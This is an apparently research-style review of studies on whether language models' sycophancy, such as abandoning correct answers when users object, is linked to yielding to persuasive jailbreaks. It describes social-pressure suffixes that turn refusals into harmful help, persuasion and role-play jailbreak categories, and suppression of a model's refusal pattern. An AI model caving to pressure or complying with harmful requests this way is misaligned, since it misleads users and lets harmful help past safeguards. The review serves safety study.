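# The link between sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility across language models

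## What is being compared: caving on facts and yielding to persuasive jailbreaks

Chat assistants built from large language models should answer questions correctly and refuse harmful requests, but social pressure from a user can undermine both. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with or please the user at the expense of truth or independent judgment. One form of it is dropping a correct answer when the user objects. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse, and some jailbreaks rely only on persuasion. The two failures may have a common cause.

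*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a model caving on a fact. A user asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and the model correctly answered China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" but gave no reason and suggested no other answer. The model apologised, changed its answer to India and thanked the user for pointing out the error. When the user asked for a final answer, the model again said India.

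That exchange dates from 2023, and current models seldom fail so easily. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) pressed wrong answers on eight recent models for three turns, with extended reasoning switched off. By the end, the models gave in on easily checked facts in only 1.3% of conversations, but on logic puzzles where it took many clues to refute the user's answer, they gave in 29.7% of the time.

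The safety failure is similar. A model refuses a plainly harmful request but complies when the same request comes with a few added words about how much the user trusts the assistant and how disappointing a refusal would be. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) test for this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* by sending each harmful request in two separate conversations, once plainly and once with a short suffix of social pressure. Direct refusal is refusal of the plain version, and refusal under pressure is refusal of the version with the suffix.

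### How post-training teaches both agreement and refusal

A model is first pre-trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good responses to a curated set of instructions. Preference training comes next. In its best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its responses score highly with the second model.

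If people like being agreed with, this procedure will reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 15,000 pairs of responses from a preference dataset published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and closeness to the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response the human preferred. Other things being equal, matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

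More recent work attributes less of the sycophancy to human raters. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open model families at every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied the "Are you sure?" kind of failure. The three base models (models fresh from pre-training) they could measure mostly kept their answers, while the released versions dropped more than half of their weakly held answers. In the model lineages with intermediate versions to test, the behaviour was present straight after supervised fine-tuning.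 Post-training therefore seems to teach models to give way, but the examples developers choose for fine-tuning may matter as much as what raters like.

Models learn to refuse during the same period of training, when developers give them examples of harmful requests and teach them to decline. Wang and colleagues point out that someone has to choose which risks these examples cover and how to word them, and that any finite set leaves gaps. Later training on harmless-looking material can also weaken refusals the model has already learned. Post-training therefore teaches a model to accommodate users broadly and to refuse a narrower range of requests, and both lessons apply when a harmful request comes with an appeal to be helpful.

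### Capitulation and its neighbours

Capitulation here means giving up a correct answer after the user pushes back. Tests for it grew out of earlier tests of whether models repeat a user's opinions. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had models answer questions from users who first described themselves and their opinions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. The questions were about topics such as politics and philosophy, so there was usually no correct answer to give up.

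A year later, Sharma and colleagues put factual questions from five datasets to five assistants, challenged each answer with the words quoted above, and then asked for a final answer. They counted apologies and changed answers separately, which matters because a model can apologise and still keep its answer. One early assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks.

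Training can make a model more likely to echo a user's opinion but less likely to abandon a correct answer. Yang and colleagues measured both behaviors at different stages of training. The small open model SmolLM3 sided with the user's stated opinion 71.4% of the time after pre-training and 91.7% of the time in its final version, while how often it gave up correct answers under rebuttal fell from 65.9% to 42.6%. The other two model families show the same pattern.

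The fall is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models rarely capitulate. The most likely explanation is a difference in method. Yao's team sent a bare objection and recorded the model's multiple-choice answer. The other study used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, and a judge model graded the free-text responses. The bare objection is a cleaner test of capitulation as defined here, because it gives no argument for changing the answer. Yao and colleagues also distinguish capitulation from deference to a claim that appears in the prompt before the model has answered, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model they tested showed that deference.

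Flattery is also distinct from caving on facts. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found one pattern in models' internal activity that accompanied agreeing with a false claim and another that accompanied praising the user. Strengthening either pattern increased the matching behaviour and left the other nearly unchanged. The false claims came in the user's first message, so the result is only indirect evidence about capitulation, but it is a good reason not to treat a gushing tone as a sign that a model will give way.

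A model should change its answer when the user is right. *FIGS* (2026) uses an old distinction from social psychology between conforming to meet other people's expectations and accepting what they say as evidence about the world. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea, counting a response as sycophantic only when the user gives a cue, the response shifts toward it, and the shift reduces accuracy, consistency or independent judgment. Revising an answer in light of good evidence does not meet the last condition, so it is not sycophancy.

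A model that caves may not have known the answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang and colleagues sorted the hard puzzles by whether each model could reliably solve them without pressure. Models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not reliably solve and in 3.5% about puzzles they could. Much of what looks like caving on hard questions is thus an unsure model following a confident user, which is less worrying than a model giving up an answer it knew.

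### What makes a jailbreak persuasive

A persuasive jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to give help it would otherwise refuse, using ordinary social influence, such as claimed authority or emotional appeal, without encoded or machine-optimised text. Most of the techniques used in studies come from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on decades of social science to sort 40 persuasion techniques into 13 strategies.

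Other jailbreaks disguise the request in a cipher or an unusual format, add a string of characters that a computer search has found effective, or assign the model a character to play. Results on these attacks may reveal little about susceptibility to social pressure. For instance, an encoded request can fail simply because the model cannot decode it, a possibility that *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) raises about its own results. In that benchmark, role-play and template attacks drew harmful responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and several other kinds of attack did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. An overall jailbreak score that pools such attacks is a poor measure of susceptibility to persuasion.

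A prompt can apply social pressure without being a jailbreak. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) added insults, demands for obedience and conditional approval to harmless questions with known answers. The pressure lowered accuracy, but no safety rule was at stake. A persuasive jailbreak may use the same pressure, but it does so to overcome a refusal.

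### The two scores

Researchers measure capitulation with a flip rate. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, define it as the percentage of initially correct answers that become incorrect after misleading persuasion:

flip rate = (initially correct answers that become wrong after pushback) ÷ (all initially correct answers)

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets eight right. The tester objects to those eight answers, and the model changes two of them to wrong ones. The flip rate is 2/8, or 25%. It excludes the two questions that the model first got wrong, because the model had no correct answer to give up. Tan and colleagues use those questions for a separate score, the share of wrong answers that the model fixes when the user offers a valid correction.

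For jailbreaks the usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (attacked requests whose response a judge counts as harmful help) ÷ (all attacked requests)

Now suppose the tester sends ten harmful requests, each with a persuasive appeal, and a judge, normally another language model, counts three of the responses as harmful help. The attack success rate is 30%. If the model also helps with one of the same ten requests when they are sent without an appeal, its baseline is 10%, and persuasion has added 20 percentage points. If all the other responses are clear refusals, direct refusal is 90% and refusal under pressure is 70%.

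Unsafe responses to plain requests can make up a large part of an attack success rate. Across the eight systems that Maple and colleagues tested, 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack. An attack success rate counts these initial failures and a flip rate excludes them, which is one of several reasons the two rates are hard to compare.

### Three meanings of a link

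The claim that capitulation and jailbreak susceptibility are linked could mean that models rank similarly on both. Researchers can test this by measuring many models and checking whether those with high flip rates also have high attack success rates. If they do, one score could help predict the other. This would not show a common cause, since a developer that takes more care over post-training might improve both behaviours by separate means.

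A stronger claim is that changing one behaviour changes the other. To test this, researchers can retrain a model to give way less, or more, without touching its refusal training, and then check whether its refusals change. Wang and colleagues start from a hypothesis of this kind, that some harmful compliance comes from excessive accommodation and not only from gaps in the refusal examples. They add that claiming a model knows a request is harmful and answers anyway to please the user requires an independent measure of whether it recognises the harm.

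The link might also be that the same tactics, such as appeals to authority or emotion, both overturn correct answers and overcome refusals. That would point to a shared weakness in how models respond to social cues. It could hold even if models ranked differently on the two scores, because developers differ in how much refusal training they add. Evidence for any one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the other two.

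Factual tests are easier to run than jailbreak tests. A factual test needs questions with an answer key and a scripted objection, and if the questions are multiple-choice, no judge model has to grade the replies. A jailbreak test needs harmful requests, a judge, people to check the judge, and some care over what is published. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly so that developers cannot train against them. If models rank alike on the two scores, a high flip rate could be an early sign of a safety weakness before anyone runs the jailbreak test.

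If the two behaviors are not linked, relying on a test of simple facts could do harm. A developer might train a model to stand by its answers, see its flip rate fall, and release it even though its refusals give way as easily as before. This is more of a concern because nearly every current model holds firm on simple facts, so the test barely distinguishes between them, and a good score is weak evidence about anything else.

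## The view that one trained tendency to please explains both

On this view, post-training gives a model a general tendency to accommodate whoever is talking to it, which makes it both sycophantic and susceptible to jailbreaks. Ackles and Whitson (2026), in *Blind Compliance*, write that "a model that is trained to seek user approval is susceptible to manipulation tactics". They argue this from how preference training works and do not test it. Liu and Lin (2025), in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, claim that training for helpfulness and social compliance leaves models with "over-optimized social priors", meaning that models copy human habits, such as yielding to authority, too closely. They count high agreeableness among the resulting weaknesses.

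The argument has four steps:

1. People who rate responses tend to reward agreement.
2. Training on their ratings gives the model a general habit of accommodating users, which reaches beyond the kinds of prompt they rated.
3. Refusing a request is a way of disagreeing with the user, so the same habit weakens refusals.
4. Pressure that overturns a correct answer should therefore also overcome a refusal.

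There is good evidence that raters reward agreement on some prompts. Researchers have partly tested whether training on such ratings gives models a general habit of pleasing users, with mixed results. The claim about refusals is an assumption, and the last step is a testable prediction.

### From raters' preferences to a habit of agreeing

In Sharma and colleagues' data, raters rewarded both agreement and truthfulness, so it is not obvious which of the two wins in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when agreement wins. In their idealised account of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training changes the probability of each possible reply according to its reward, the score that predicts how much raters would like it:

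new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly training favors reward. When a user states a false belief, the model can either agree or correct the user. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher for agreeing replies than for corrections. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, and this average is 2 for agreeing replies and 1 for corrections, then after training it agrees 0.6/1.3, or about 46%, of the time. With the same averages, a model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time ends up at about 2%, because there is little agreement to amplify. This may partly explain why models still correct users about facts they reliably get right.

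Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user had challenged an earlier answer. The researchers then had a model generate several replies to each prompt and selected the one with the highest score. Generating more replies made the selected reply more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and less sycophantic on the others.

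This is the best evidence for the first half of the argument, but it also exposes a weakness in the second half. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so training pushed against sycophancy there. If raters prefer refusals when a request is harmful, training on their preferences should likewise strengthen refusals, even while it makes the model more agreeable elsewhere. The view therefore requires the habit of agreeing to carry over from prompts where raters reward it to harmful requests. Shapira and colleagues did not test refusals, so their work does not show whether this happens.

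Raters may reward agreement because they find a supportive reply more considerate, but they may also share the user's misconception and prefer the reply that matches their own belief. In the second case, the model learns a common mistake rather than a habit of pleasing. Shapira and colleagues suggest comparing raters who wrote the prompt themselves with raters who did not, since shared misconceptions should matter more in the first group, but they have not run that comparison.

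### When giving way enters a model

If post-training creates the tendency to please, base models should mostly lack it. The strongest support for this is Yao and colleagues' finding that giving in to a bare objection is largely a post-trained behaviour. They tested 13 versions of models from five lineages, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, open models whose developers also release intermediate versions. A reply that named a wrong answer changed models' answers more than a bare objection did. Post-trained models switched to the named answer on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came with the original question. But the Llama 3.1 base model also switched on about half of its correct answers when a reply named a wrong one, regardless of how confident it had been.

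Among post-trained models, too, certainty often made little difference. Every post-trained version of OLMo 2 gave up all of its most confident answers in this test. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's remark as evidence would keep its confident answers more often. Such compliance is close to what the view requires, but post-training doesn't always produce it. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5 gave up nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones, a smaller share than its base model gave up. The preference stage had no consistent effect either, reducing capitulation to a bare objection in Tülu 3 but increasing it in OLMo 2.

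Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared base and post-trained versions of five models on seven kinds of misleading cue. In four of the five, the base model switched from the correct answer to the one the cue suggested only 0.2% to 4% as many times as the post-trained version. In the fifth, Qwen2.5, the base model switched about one and a half times as often as the post-trained version, possibly because its developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter and write some of the pretraining data. In OLMo 2, the share of correct answers lost to a cue rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

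These results are hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' finding that every base model defers to a claim in the prompt. Yao's team attribute the difference to their measure, which recorded how far a claim shifted the model's probabilities even when its answer stayed the same. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in their own tests, when the claim came with the question, post-trained models generally changed their answers less often than base models did.

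*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), a larger study, adds a further complication. It followed 30 model lineages through 741 saved versions. The researchers wrote a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then measured how much more often the model reversed that verdict under pressure than after a neutral remark. In most lineages, the models already gave way before post-training, which then moved the average up or down. The timing often matched the introduction of instruction-style data. When OLMo 3 7B's developers added such data late in pretraining, the extra reversals caused by an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps. In Apertus 8B, supervised fine-tuning raised the figure from 10 points to 27.

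Models may more readily abandon a verdict they did not produce, so Huang and Cai's figures do not directly contradict Yao's. Together, though, the studies favour a revised version of the view. Learning to behave like an assistant seems to matter more consistently than learning from raters' preferences. It could still produce a general tendency to please, since example conversations mostly show an assistant doing what the user wants.

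### Whether it is one tendency

Only one of the seven cues that Gupta and colleagues used was a user's opinion. Others included irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong answers, and a tendency to please does not obviously explain why a model would copy a wrong example. Post-training may therefore make models more responsive to everything in the prompt, which would also make them agree with users more.

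Gupta and colleagues also looked for a shared cause inside the models. For each cue, they found a pattern of internal activity that separated the cases where the model gave way from those where it resisted, then subtracted that pattern to see if the correct answer came back. In Llama 3.1, subtracting a cue's own pattern restored 29.2% of the lost answers on average. Subtracting the pattern for a different cue restored 21.9%, and a random pattern restored 0.8%. The cues therefore share a good deal of their effect, which gives the view some support. But each cue's own pattern worked best, and the overlap between patterns varied across models. The study did not include the "Are you sure?" challenge or any harmful requests.

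*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) makes the related argument that sycophantic behaviour can have different causes. A model may agree because it is uncertain, defers to apparent authority or avoids conflict, and two models with the same sycophancy score may agree for different reasons. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base gave way on different questions, depending on their post-training. For Tülu 3 8B, the version saved after preference training was a good guide to which questions the final model would give way on, but another model built on the same base was a poor one. If a model's average sycophancy is such a poor guide to which moral questions it will give way on, it may be an even poorer guide to which harmful requests the model will help with.

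### Treating a refusal as a disagreement

Extending the view from facts to safety relies on an analogy. Wang and colleagues compare a user who wants a bad plan endorsed with a user who wants harmful help and says a helpful assistant would trust them. In both cases, doing what the user wants conflicts with independent judgement. The analogy is reasonable, but a refusal need not contradict anything the user believes, and developers train refusals directly, with dedicated examples. Wang and colleagues say that earlier findings on sycophancy "motivate, but do not establish" the idea that accommodation causes some harmful compliance.

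Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni make the connection more boldly in *PARROT*, arguing that subtle social cues can open "new control pathways that circumvent established safety mechanisms". They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice knowledge questions, once plainly and once with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician. GPT-5 gave the false answer 4% of the time, GPT-4 80% and the smallest Qwen2.5 model 94%. None of the questions was a harmful request, so the results don't show whether an expert's claim would get a model past a refusal. The claim also came with the question, so the benchmark measures deference to a claim in the prompt rather than capitulation.

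Some of Çelebi and colleagues' own results fit the view poorly. GPT-4 followed the false expert on 98% of questions about global facts but only 43% of those in elementary mathematics. The researchers attribute this to models conforming more where they are less certain, which doesn't require a tendency to please. They also found that post-training reduced how often two small Qwen3.5 models followed the false claim, by 12.6 percentage points in one and 27.3 in the other.

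### Agreeableness as the common cause

Earlier research looked for the common cause in personality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, gave models the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which places people on four scales: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Each model answered it 30 times with the options in random order, and the researchers averaged the results. They tested jailbreaks on 16 versions of one Llama 2 model, which another team had fine-tuned to express the 16 personality types. Versions that scored higher on extraversion, intuition or feeling were jailbroken more often. For extraversion, the increase ranged from 1.46% with the weakest of three attacks to 15.9% with the strongest.

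The connection with pleasing comes from the feeling scale, which in people correlates with agreeableness, a trait that involves cooperating and avoiding conflict. Zhang and colleagues inferred that models with more of the feeling trait are easier to jailbreak because they give more accommodating responses. They did not measure agreeableness or sycophancy in these models. The attacks did not rely on persuasion either, and one of them used ciphers. Fine-tuning alone can also weaken refusals, so the 16 versions may have differed because of their training data rather than anything resembling personality.

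Another result from the same study counts against the inference. Zhang and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 11 pairs of base and post-trained models and found that post-training usually raised scores for extraversion, sensing and judging. They report no such general shift towards feeling. If post-training made models agreeable in the way the argument supposes, it should have raised feeling scores too.

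More recent evidence seems stronger, but the results vary widely between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of up to r = 0.87 between agreeableness and sycophancy, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The figure comes from *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), for which Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai wrote 275 characters ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They had 13 small open models play each character, fill in an agreeableness questionnaire as that character, and respond to users who stated an opinion and asked for agreement. The 0.87 correlation was in Llama 3.1 8B, where the more agreeable characters agreed with users much more often. The correlation was positive and statistically significant in nine models, but in the largest, GPT-OSS 20B, it was −0.48.

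This correlation is across characters played by one model. It does not show that more agreeable models are more sycophantic, which a comparison with jailbreak rates would need. A model that agrees a lot while playing an accommodating mediator may just be playing the part well. Models usually agreed less when playing a character than as ordinary assistants. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 36% of opinions as an ordinary assistant and 5% on average in character. The prompts asked for opinions, so they could not test whether models abandon correct answers, and Shah and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

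Personality questionnaires are weak evidence about models for more basic reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's answers often changed when they changed the order of the options. Most values of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, were below 0.3. Averaging 30 runs gives a steadier score, but the score still describes how the model answers questions about itself, and the model may behave quite differently under pressure from a user. Models also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, a problem Shah and colleagues note from earlier research. Half of the items in their own questionnaire are worded in reverse, so a model that agrees with everything gets a middling score. This may explain the agreeableness scores from Qwen 3 0.6B, which agreed with every user opinion but gave its characters an average of 0.54 out of 1,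 with little variation.

Changing a model's behaviour is a better test than asking it about itself. Kelkar and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of two models to move them towards particular roles. Critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge made both models agree less with users' opinions. Conformist roles such as a peacekeeper barely raised agreement in Gemma 2 27B, though they should have raised it if agreeableness were a single tendency that could be turned up or down. The other model, Qwen 3 32B, already agreed with users 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

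### What the view predicts

If one trained tendency explains both sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility, models with high flip rates should also have high attack success rates on persuasive jailbreaks. The relationship should be clearest in how much a model's refusal rate drops under pressure, since a model that helps with a plain harmful request may simply lack refusal training. Tan and colleagues tested nine models on both factual and safety questions, which allows a first check of this prediction.

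If one tendency to please explains both behaviours, training a model to be less sycophantic should also strengthen its refusals under pressure, and fine-tuning it to be warmer should weaken them, even if the training data contain no harmful requests. Refusals of direct requests should change less, since these requests put less social pressure on the model. A large drop in sycophancy with no change in refusal under pressure would be evidence against this view.

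If one trained tendency to please explains both sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility, the tactics that overturn the most correct answers should also overcome the most refusals. Yao and colleagues found that a user insisting on a wrong answer swayed models more than a professor's opinion did, so insistence should also work better than citing an expert at getting models to comply with harmful requests. But base models already responded more to the insistent user. Finding the same order for refusals would therefore suggest a shared response to social cues, but it wouldn't show that post-training created that response.

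## The view that holding a fact and refusing harm are separate abilities

The opposing view is that holding on to a correct answer and refusing a harmful request require different abilities. To keep its answer under pressure, a model must have learned the relevant fact or be able to check the user's claim. To refuse, it must recognise that a request is harmful and have learned to decline requests of that kind. A model that is poor at logic may give up a correct answer to a hard puzzle but still turn down dangerous requests, because its developer trained it thoroughly to do so. A more capable model with little refusal training may keep its correct answers under pressure and still help with almost anything.

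If this view is right, giving up a correct fact and complying with a harmful request are alike only in that the model does what the user wants. Preventing the first would take better knowledge or more careful checking, while preventing the second would take better safety training.

### What eight models conceded under pressure

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* provides the best evidence on the factual half of this argument. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues put 200 questions to eight models from eight developers, with 50 questions each on common facts, reasoning problems, open questions and mental health. In each four-turn conversation, the user first asked the question without giving an opinion, then spent three turns pushing a wrong answer or, where no correct answer existed, a particular opinion or choice. The researchers ran each question under 13 conditions. In one, the user only repeated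 the claim, and in the other twelve, the user introduced it with a fallacious argument or an expression of emotion. The researchers tested all eight models with extended reasoning off, then repeated the whole test on two of them with reasoning at its maximum.

Two judge models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled almost 104,000 replies. They agreed on at least 95.7% of the replies in every configuration, and the main analysis used only replies on which they agreed. Three human annotators labelled a sample of 120 of these replies, and their majority label matched the judges' label on 118.

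The main measure, adoption, is the share of conversations that ended with the model endorsing the user's claim, excluding those in which its first reply already endorsed it. Adoption is broader than a flip rate because it also covers questions with no correct answer and conversations in which the model started with a different wrong answer. The rates below pool the eight models with reasoning off.

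| Type of question | What could help a model resist | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored facts | Recalling one fact | 1.3% |
| Shallow logic puzzles | Checking one clue | 6.4% |
| Linear equations | Substituting the user's values into an equation | 6.4% |
| Deep logic puzzles | Combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Unknowable quantities | Training not to invent facts | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | Training to stay neutral | 13.1% |
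| Personal choices | Neither a check nor a trained rule | 77.0% |

The puzzles show most clearly how the difficulty of checking a claim affects whether models accept it. Each puzzle gives clues about who lives in which house and what they own, and the user might insist that the Dane owns the dog. Yang and colleagues measured how hard such a claim is to check by the smallest number of clues that together rule it out. They asked two questions about each puzzle, one where a single clue refuted the user's answer and one where it took at least four. All eight models gave in more often on the question that took more clues, by between 7.3 and 43.1 percentage points, although the puzzle and its clues were identical. Where refuting the claim took 12 or 16 clues, the rate at which models adopted the user's answer reached 48.0%.

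A model can sometimes resist a wrong answer without knowing the right one. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the linear equations, yet it was endorsing the user's wrong solution at the end of only 1.2% of conversations. It endorsed that solution at some point in 27.6% of them.

When a question had no checkable answer, whether models went along with the user depended on their training. Models learn not to invent precise figures and not to take sides in political disputes, and most of them usually followed both rules. No comparable rule covers personal choices, such as whether to relax with a warm bath or a slow walk, and models mostly endorsed whatever the user preferred. That is often harmless, so the 77.0% figure better describes how models behave when they have little reason to resist than how often they fail.

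Models also kept some rules better than others. Gemini 3 Flash took the user's side on contested policy in only 2.3% of conversations but accepted an invented figure in 35.6%. Refusing harmful requests could be another rule that developers can teach well or badly regardless of the rest. But Yang and colleagues tested no harmful requests, so their study supports this only by analogy.

### Which factors mattered most

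To compare the influence of task, model and pressure tactic, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a conversation ends in adoption. They measured its fit with McFadden's R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model ÷ log-likelihood of a model that knows only the average rate)

A value of 0 means that the predictions are no better than guessing the average every time, and higher values mean better predictions. The full model scored 0.523. The researchers then removed one factor at a time, along with its interactions with the others. Removing the type of task lowered the score by 0.485, removing the identity of the language model lowered it by 0.139, and removing the pressure tactic lowered it by 0.009. These drops add up to more than 0.523 because removing either of two interacting factors also removes what they explain jointly.

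The type of question therefore predicts whether a model will give in much better than which model it is. This counts against the idea that each model has a general level of agreeableness. But the size of the task effect depends on which tasks the researchers chose. Their questions ranged from the capital of France to how to spend an evening, and a narrower range would have produced a smaller effect.

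### Losing a known answer or following a confident user

Models were far more likely to concede a deep puzzle when they could not reliably solve it. Yang and colleagues judged whether a model could solve a puzzle from its first answers to that puzzle in the other twelve conditions. They counted the puzzle as solvable if at least 80% of those answers were right and as unsolvable if at most 20% were. Models conceded in 11 of 310 conversations about solvable puzzles (3.5%) and in 114 of 321 about unsolvable ones (35.5%).

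Models gave up correct answers more often on puzzles they could not reliably solve. After answering correctly, they conceded in 27 of 70 conversations about puzzles they usually got wrong, compared with 9 of 301 about puzzles they usually solved. A flip rate counts all 36 concessions as capitulation, although three-quarters of them probably involved lucky guesses.

At the maximum reasoning setting, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a wrong answer on any reasoning problem. Claude Sonnet 5 solved every deep puzzle, up from 69.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1%, up from 24.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed about 90% of users' personal choices, so it stopped conceding puzzles without becoming less agreeable about those choices. This is what the separate-abilities view predicts. The result for Claude Sonnet 5 is less clear because its endorsement of personal choices also fell, from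 44.2% to 25.2%.

Other work suggests that uncertainty explains only part of capitulation. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times each and measured how much their answers varied:

uncertainty = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of runs in which the model chose a given option, and the sum is over all options. A model that always picks the same option has an uncertainty of 0, and one that splits evenly between two options has an uncertainty of 1. The researchers then had a user suggest a new, incorrect option. On questions in medicine, economics and business, models with some uncertainty switched to it 29.9% to 39.6% of the time on average, depending on the subject. In economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched on 77.2% of the questions where its answers had varied and on 7.0% of those where they had not.

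Models still switched answers on between 10.1% and 29.0% of the questions they had answered identically every time, which Guo and colleagues call pure sycophancy. That label may be too strong, because they did not check whether the original answers were correct, and a model can consistently give a wrong answer without being able to defend it. The figures are still high enough to cast doubt on the strongest version of the separate-abilities view, in which a model gives up an answer only because it lacks the knowledge to defend it.

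### Recognising harm without declining

On the safety side, the view requires that a model can know something is wrong and still not refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports evidence of this in OLMo 3, whose developer releases versions from throughout training. During pretraining, the model formed internal patterns that distinguish moral from neutral content, and these largely survived post-training. The pattern behind refusals, however, was mostly new. Its similarity to the nearest equivalent in the base model was 0.155, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

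When Reblitz-Richardson suppressed the refusal pattern, the model stopped refusing, but its score on moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). The model had refused only a quarter of the test requests before, so the suppression had little refusal to remove. The main causal test also covered only this model, and a comparison with three others gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1, for example, refusals seemed to draw on moral content more broadly. Much of the tendency to capitulate also appears during post-training, so the late appearance of refusal does not by itself separate it from sycophancy.

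*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) compares sycophancy and refusal more directly by tracing both through Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers looked for the connections between the model's components that produce the internal pattern associated with each behaviour. For refusal, 699 of about 261,000 connections were enough to rebuild almost all of the pattern after the researchers removed it. For sycophancy, the smallest connected set that met their standard contained 16,451 connections.

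The two patterns also differed in how much they explained. After the researchers disabled a set of connections important for refusal, restoring the refusal pattern alone brought back 94.2% of the lost refusal signal. Replacing the sycophancy pattern removed only 29.7% of the model's shift towards sycophantic answers. Refusal in this model therefore looks more compact than sycophancy, as one would expect of separate mechanisms. But Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn against comparing the numbers of connections directly, and sets of different sizes can still overlap. They also instructed the model to be sycophantic, which is quite different from the model abandoning a correct answer under pressure.

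*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Failed refusals involved a shift towards carrying out a procedure, while sycophantic feedback involved a broader weakening of independent evaluation.

In ordinary use, too, models may refuse harm and still flatter. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts and had a judge model score the responses for sycophancy from 1 to 5. Without added instructions to resist, scores averaged 1.72 for requests to help with unethical acts and 3.27 for demands for praise. Whether a response refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores. Part of the gap between the two averages comes from the choice of prompts, since a request for praise usually contains nothing harmful to refuse.

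### The parts of sycophancy

If sycophancy is itself several behaviours with separate mechanisms, it is less plausible that one tendency accounts for sycophancy and failed refusals together. Vennemeyer and colleagues, who separated agreeing with a false claim from praising the user, also studied a third behaviour, agreeing with a true claim. They used arithmetic and simple facts that the model reliably got right when nobody suggested an answer, so that ignorance could not pass for sycophancy. For each behaviour they calculated a direction in the model's internal activity:

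direction = average activity with the behaviour − average activity without it

In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise had little similarity to either of them at any layer. The model thus seems to represent agreement in general at first, and to separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones only in later layers.

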